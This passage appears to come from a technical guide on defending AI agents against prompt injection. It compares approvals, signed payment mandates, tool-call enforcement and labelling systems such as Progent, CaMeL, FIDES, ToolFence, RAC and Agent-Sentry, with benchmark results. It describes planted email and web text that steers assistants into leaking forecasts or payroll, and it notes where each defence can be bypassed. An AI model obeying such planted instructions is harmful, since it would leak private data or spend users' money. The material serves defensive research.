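| The exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
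| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the likely result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The extra information appears to help, but the advantage of the last display over the plain log is uncertain. The adjusted advantage was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The reviewers also had more reason to be suspicious than an office worker would, since unsafe requests are normally much rarer. Even so, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display.

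The program that tracked where each file came from did better without a reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block actions automatically, the share of attacks that one small model carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Approvals are most useful for decisions that a rule can't settle, so the finance director shouldn't have to approve forecasts for people whom the file store could refuse.

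### Signed payment mandates

Google applied similar ideas to shopping in its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol records a shopper's permission in mandates, digitally signed statements that the other parties to a purchase can check.

In the version Google announced, a shopper who is present approves a cart mandate, which fixes the items, price and merchant. Her device signs it with a key the shopping agent doesn't control. If the agent changes the price or adds an item, the signature no longer matches. From a separate payment mandate, the card network and the bank learn that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

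A cart mandate therefore binds most of what an approval needs to bind, and the merchant doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what the shopper wanted. But it can't prove that she read the cart, and many of Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved unsafe requests even when shown the exact parameters. The display must also be accurate, because a shopper who sees a false summary can produce a valid signature for a purchase other than the one described to her.

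Purchases made while the shopper is away are harder to protect. She signs an intent mandate in advance, with limits such as a type of product, a maximum price and a deadline. Suppose she allows the agent to buy running shoes for up to $120. A merchant could plant text on a product page that gets the agent to choose a poor pair for $119. The protocol would not stop the purchase, because it would be within her limits and every signature would be valid.

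She could set narrower limits, such as a particular model from a shop she knows, but then the agent would have less to decide for her. A payment mandate also doesn't restrict what the agent reveals while shopping, such as her address or other purchases. If she later disputes the charge, the merchant can produce her signature. This protects the merchant against false complaints, but it could make it harder for a shopper whose agent was deceived to get her money back.

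## Checking each action outside the model

A finance director can't approve every search and lookup her assistant makes, but a program can check them all. The model only proposes tool calls. An enforcement point, which is code outside the model, allows or refuses each call before it takes effect. AGATE, the gate that refuses forged approvals, is one example.

A filter scores text, whereas an enforcement point examines a structured call, such as `send_mail(to="stranger@supplier.example", attachment="forecast.xlsx")`. Code can compare that address with a list and get the same answer every time, no matter how persuasive the text that led the model to write the call. An agent normally affects the outside world only through its tools, so one check can cover everything it does there. But every call has to pass through the check, as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires. If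 the agent can also run uninspected shell commands, an attacker will use those to bypass the check.

The difficult part is deciding what to compare each call with. Designers have tried written rules, the origin of the data, the user's request and the record of earlier calls. Each choice requires the company to trust something different.

### Rules for each tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of rules, each naming a tool and the parameter values it may receive, and refuses any call that no rule allows. The right rules depend on the task. For example, the agent should be allowed to send email when the user asks it to message Alice, but not when the user asks for an inbox summary. Progent therefore has a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more.

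This is risky, because the model proposing the changes reads tool results that may contain planted text. The safeguard is a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. It compares the calls that the old and new rules allow:

`allowed(new rules) ⊆ allowed(old rules)`

If this is true, the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. An expansion needs approval. In an example that Shi and colleagues give, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

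1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. The solver detects an expansion, and an approver accepts it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The new rule allows messages to that name only, so it takes effect without approval.
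4. One of the recent emails contains a planted order to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model falls for it and proposes a rule for sending mail, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. But the solver can't distinguish step 2 from step 4, since in both an email leads to a request for new tools. A company can set Progent to refuse every expansion of permissions, which would have ended the legitimate task at step 2, or to accept every one, which would have let the attack through. Progent guarantees that permissions never grow silently, but whoever approves the expansions can still make the wrong decision.

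### Keeping the plan away from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents planted text from influencing the choice of tools. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed using two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the system, describes its policies as ordinary functions that receive a proposed call with its tags and return "allow" or "deny". CaMeL trusts the user's request, the interpreter, the policies and some of the tools, but it doesn't need to trust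 the quarantined model.

Suppose the finance director writes, "Find the auditor's address in my last email and send her the latest revenue forecast." The last email is from the stranger. It gives his own address as the auditor's, and hidden text orders any assistant reading it to send the payroll too. The program below adapts an example from *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025):

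```
1  email = get_last_email()
2  address = ask_quarantined_model(
       "Find the auditor's address", email, EmailAddress)
3  forecast = find_file("latest revenue forecast")
4  send_mail(to=address, attachment=forecast)
```

- **Before line 1**, the privileged model writes the whole program. It has seen only the director's request, so the stranger's email can't add a line.
- **Line 1** fetches the email. The interpreter stores the text and tags it as outside mail, and the privileged model still doesn't see it.
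- **Line 2** gives the text to the quarantined model. That model may try to obey the order about the payroll, but it has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. It returns the stranger's address. The interpreter gives this address the same tag as the email it came from.
- **Line 3** fetches the forecast, which the interpreter tags with the people who may read it.
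- **Line 4** makes the interpreter run the policy for sending mail. The address came from outside mail and belongs to nobody who may read the forecast, so the policy refuses the call or asks the director.

Splitting the models stops the payroll order, but only the tags stop the false address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar case formally. Without tags, planted text can get the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Tags prevent that message from being sent. A refused call can still leak information about the notes if the attacker sees its parameters, but an attacker who sees only the name of the refused tool learns nothing.

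The tag on the address doesn't show whether the address is correct. In one example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a CaMeL-style program finds the right recipient despite an injection, but the address keeps its untrusted label. A policy based only on the source would also have stopped line 4 if the auditor had written the email herself. The company could list her address as trusted, but someone has to write and maintain such lists. Willison says this makes him "deeply nervous", because after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

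CaMeL also works poorly for requests whose steps depend on what the assistant finds. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that designs like CaMeL return no context from the quarantined model to the privileged one. If the director writes, "Do whatever the auditor asks in her last email," the privileged model can't choose the right tools because it never receives the auditor's request.

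CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long plan can do a lot of work before a refusal stops it. Its policies can't easily express rules about the whole run, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of the paths it could take and tests such rules on every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

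### Labels on everything the planner reads

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also labels data, but it applies the labels to the planner's whole conversation. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can mark data as public or secret, or list its permitted readers. When the planner combines x and y, the result is untrusted if either one is, and its readers are those permitted to see both:

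`readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)`

Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project and wants it sent to her manager. Once the planner has read an outside email, FIDES treats everything the planner produces afterwards as untrusted. A policy can then block the planner from sending mail to outside addresses, whether or not the email contained an attack. FIDES trusts the user's messages, the agent's configuration and the labels that tools attach to their results.

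A single outside email could therefore prevent the planner from doing much for the rest of the task. To avoid this, FIDES puts the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs something from the email, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer. The answer may be false, but a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL and FIDES both use this two-model split to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

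With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES. Without rules on what the planner could do next, hiding the text did not stop every attack.

### Permissions drawn from the user's request

An attacker can sometimes do harm by changing only the details of an action the user requested. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the attacker can leave the payment call in place and replace the account number. A rule that permits payments without checking the account number will allow this.

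*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses such substitutions by fixing the parameters as well as the tool. Before the agent reads anything else, a separate language model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. This model sees only the request and a reviewed list of the tools. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and puts each parameter in one of these categories:

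- A sensitive value must match the user's request or a trusted record fixed in advance.
- A derived value must appear in the output of a particular tool, such as the one that reads the bill.
- A free value, such as the wording of a message, can be anything.

If the user asks for one payment of $100 to BillPay, ordinary code allows `send_money(BillPay, 100)` once. It refuses the same payment to Mallory and a second payment to BillPay. Planted text can supply data but can't add to the actions the code permits.

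The first set of permissions may omit a step the task needs. A reviewing model, isolated from the agent, can then grant a permission for that step, and the code checks the call again. Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, a benchmark that includes planted text and poisoned memory. Removing the parameter checks raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model left the attack success rate about the same but reduced task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%.

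Another test covered 285 unauthorised calls. Checking only the tool stopped 31 of them. Checking the source of the parameters stopped 23 more, checking the stage of the task stopped another 113, and limiting repeated use stopped another 113. The researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test themselves, so the last two numbers don't show that those checks matter most in practice. The remaining five calls all got through for the same reason, discussed below, which matters for the support mailbox.

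### Comparing a call with earlier ones

Each tool call in a sequence can be permissible even when the sequence as a whole isn't. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to find free times in her calendar. The assistant also has standing permission to search her email and send messages. After reading the calendar, it searches her email for context, infers a conflict and sends someone a message about rescheduling. Its permissions allow every call, but Alice asked only for free times.

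Their system, RAC, begins each session with a grant, which is a statement of what the session may do. A separate authorisation system supplies the grant, so RAC doesn't derive it from the user's words. Every call that RAC accepts can keep or narrow the remaining authority:

`authority after a step = authority before it ∩ what the step supports`

A later call must fit within what remains, and any data it uses must come from the grant or from the recorded output of an accepted step. In the example, RAC refuses the email search, so the assistant never reaches the message. A refused call adds nothing to the history, and the assistant can't use it to justify a later one.

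RAC missed none of the unsafe steps in TraceBench, a set of 1,248 workflows, 1,008 of which contained a step it should block. The best simple alternative, a list of permitted tools combined with a record of resources already used, missed 509. But the researchers built TraceBench from the same rules that RAC enforces, so the result mostly shows that the program implements them correctly. On workflows that a language model had written without knowing the rules, RAC blocked 207 of the 223 unsafe steps it encountered. It also blocks steps that combine data from two earlier steps, so it would block a summary of two reports even if the user had authorised both.

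*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) compares a call with past successful runs instead of with a written grant. It records where each parameter came from and passes the call through up to three checks. First, a classifier compares the call's pattern of tools and sources with patterns from earlier harmless runs and attacks. If the pattern is ambiguous, the second check looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, on a list from earlier harmless runs and confirms that they came from a trusted source. A language model judges any calls that the first two checks don't settle.

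The source of a value, such as an email address, matters because the same value can be innocent in one task and harmful in another. Sequeira and colleagues describe a benchmark in which some users ask the agent to email Lily White, while in other cases planted text instructs the agent to email her without the user's knowledge. A list of permitted recipients can't separate these cases because it either includes her or leaves her out. Agent-Sentry can detect that her address came from untrusted text and that the user never asked for an email.

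This is weaker than a fixed rule because the classifier learns from examples and, like a filter, can make mistakes. It also relies on the agent's own model to identify where each value came from, although the software verifies some of these results. Unlike RAC, Agent-Sentry doesn't require anyone to write a grant, so it is easier to add to an existing agent.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from late 2025, limits an agent's design instead of checking its calls. In a single session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision. Willison uses the term "the lethal trifecta" for a similar combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

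The support mailbox has all three properties. The company could remove its access to private files, so that it answers only from published documents, or stop it from replying outside the company. Either change would keep the forecast from the stranger even if nobody recognised his message as an attack. Haber similarly advises that a workflow open to unauthenticated senders should never both read sensitive data and reply outside. But the chief financial officer would also need someone's approval to get his forecast from the mailbox, at least when he writes from outside.

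An agent with two properties can still be dangerous if other programs act on its output. The public agent in Google's Agent Development Kit repository read strangers' text and posted comments. It arguably had no private data worth stealing, but its comments could start a more powerful agent.

### What the checks cost

Li and colleagues tested several defences on the same models and attacks, so their results allow a direct comparison. These are for Alibaba's Qwen3-max, with task completion measured without an attack:

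| Benchmark | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL | Attacks, ToolFence | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted text) | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB (planted text and poisoned memory) | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
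| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

On 200 AgentDojo cases, an agent took 6.3 seconds on average with no defense, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. CaMeL is slow largely because it repeatedly asks a model to write code. Li and colleagues developed ToolFence and may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as their own system. Still, the large drop in completed tasks under CaMeL is easy to explain, because many tasks depend on information that its planner can't see.

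The other results come from separate tests. Their rows don't rank the systems, because the tests used different attacks and counted different things:

| System | Benchmark and model | Attacks or unsafe steps that got through | Effect on ordinary work | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | Little change, according to Shi and colleagues | Approval for 6% of rule changes |
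| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | None | 8% more tasks than a basic planner under policy checks | 6.3% lower task completion with the checks off |
| RAC | Model-written workflows, replayed without a model | 7.2% | No legitimate step refused | Under 0.4 milliseconds for 99% of steps, measured on TraceBench |
| Agent-Sentry, with a rule-based first check | Recorded AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | 6.8% | 87.1% of harmless runs allowed | 5.5 seconds per run in total |

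These tests all date from 2025 or later, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model. With o1, another 2024 model, FIDES's advantage over the basic planner rose to 16%.

Agent-Sentry's summary gives better figures than the table, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. Those figures come from testing the system on the same runs the researchers used to build its rules and lists, while the table uses runs not used to build it. When the researchers trained the version with a learned classifier on their own benchmark and tested it on these runs, it allowed only 64.4% of the harmless ones.

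Sequeira and colleagues also tested Progent and CaMeL, and the results depended heavily on the set-up. On the AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs, Progent blocked 88.4% of attacks and allowed 93.7% of the harmless work. On their own benchmark, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of the harmless work. They gave Progent one policy for each agent, although Shi and colleagues designed it to write rules for each task, so this was a demanding test of its rule language, not a test of the whole system. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn but completed only 31.0% of the harmless work.

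### Wrong rules and harmful permitted actions

Code enforces a bad rule as consistently as a good one. Progent and ToolFence both use language models to write permissions, which can be too broad or too narrow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that planted text might lead its update mechanism to relax them.

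Li and colleagues saw something similar on AgentLAB. The attacker spread false instructions across several records until a harmful action looked necessary for the task, and the reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions. An attacker who can't change the code can still try to mislead the model that supplies its rules. Those permissions probably explain some of the successful attacks on AgentLAB, where 29.4% succeeded, compared with none on AgentDojo.

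A permitted action can also cause harm. If the director tells the assistant to pay the account named in a bill, ToolFence can check that the account number came from that bill, but the number will pass even if the stranger wrote the bill. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Sentry has the same problem with a fake invoice that looks genuine. CaMeL keeps planted text from adding a call, but the text can still make an answer wrong, and the plan will use that answer in a call the policy allows.

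Planted text can still get the model to describe a bill as already approved, because the false summary requires no forbidden call. Agent-Sentry explicitly excludes attacks that change only the assistant's answer. A system with labels could warn the director that the summary came from an untrusted document, but it couldn't determine whether the summary was true.

### When the stranger counts as the user

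The five unauthorised payments that ToolFence missed all came from one task, in which the user's request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". ToolFence found the same account in the payment and the request, so it allowed the payment. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation, since checking where a value came from can't detect a false value that the user supplied.

At the support mailbox, the whole request can come from the attacker. ToolFence starts from an "authenticated" request but relies on other software to authenticate it. Sequeira and colleagues likewise assume that the user is trustworthy. If the workflow passes on the attacker's message as the user's request, ToolFence will create one permission to read the forecast and another to send it to the attacker. Both calls then match the request. They will probably also fit a pattern familiar to Agent-Sentry,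 with the recipient's address coming from a source it trusts. Workflow identity hijacking therefore passes these checks, as it does a monitor that compares each action with the task.

The company could instead treat incoming mail as untrusted data and the director's standing instruction to answer it as the user's request. A strict policy in CaMeL or FIDES would then stop the stranger's message from causing any sensitive action. It would also stop the chief financial officer's message from doing so, since both arrive as untrusted mail.

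Labels that list permitted readers work better. If the forecast's label lists only the director and the officer, CaMeL or FIDES can stop the assistant from sending it to the stranger's address, no matter who asked. Someone has to create that label, perhaps by copying the file store's list of readers. The label protects only against disclosure. If the stranger asks the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, no secret leaves the company, so the list of readers doesn't apply.

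The same confusion can arise between agents, when one agent's output becomes another's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines how text planted in a database can pass from one agent to the next. If the second agent accepts a message containing that text as its user's request, it loses the separation between user requests and untrusted data that CaMeL depends on.

A credential tied to the requester solves the problem at the mailbox, because the file store can check whether the stranger has a right to the forecast, even though the call matches his request. But the credential can't always protect someone who does have that right. If the director is the requester and text planted in an invoice asks for the forecast, a check that compares the call with her request can block it. That check can also catch an altered recipient when the officer properly asks for a copy.

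The intersection rule, which requires permission from the requester, the assistant and the task, needs both kinds of evidence. Token exchange can establish the requester's permissions, while Progent or ToolFence can work out and enforce the task's. RAC is designed to receive its grant from outside, so a company could base the grant on both the requester's identity and the task. But RAC doesn't check whether the grant is too broad. If the company gives every mailbox session the director's full authority, RAC will carry that authority from one step to the next.

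Neither kind of evidence helps if the stranger steals the officer's login and uses it to ask for the forecast. The file store then applies the officer's access rights, and the call matches the request.
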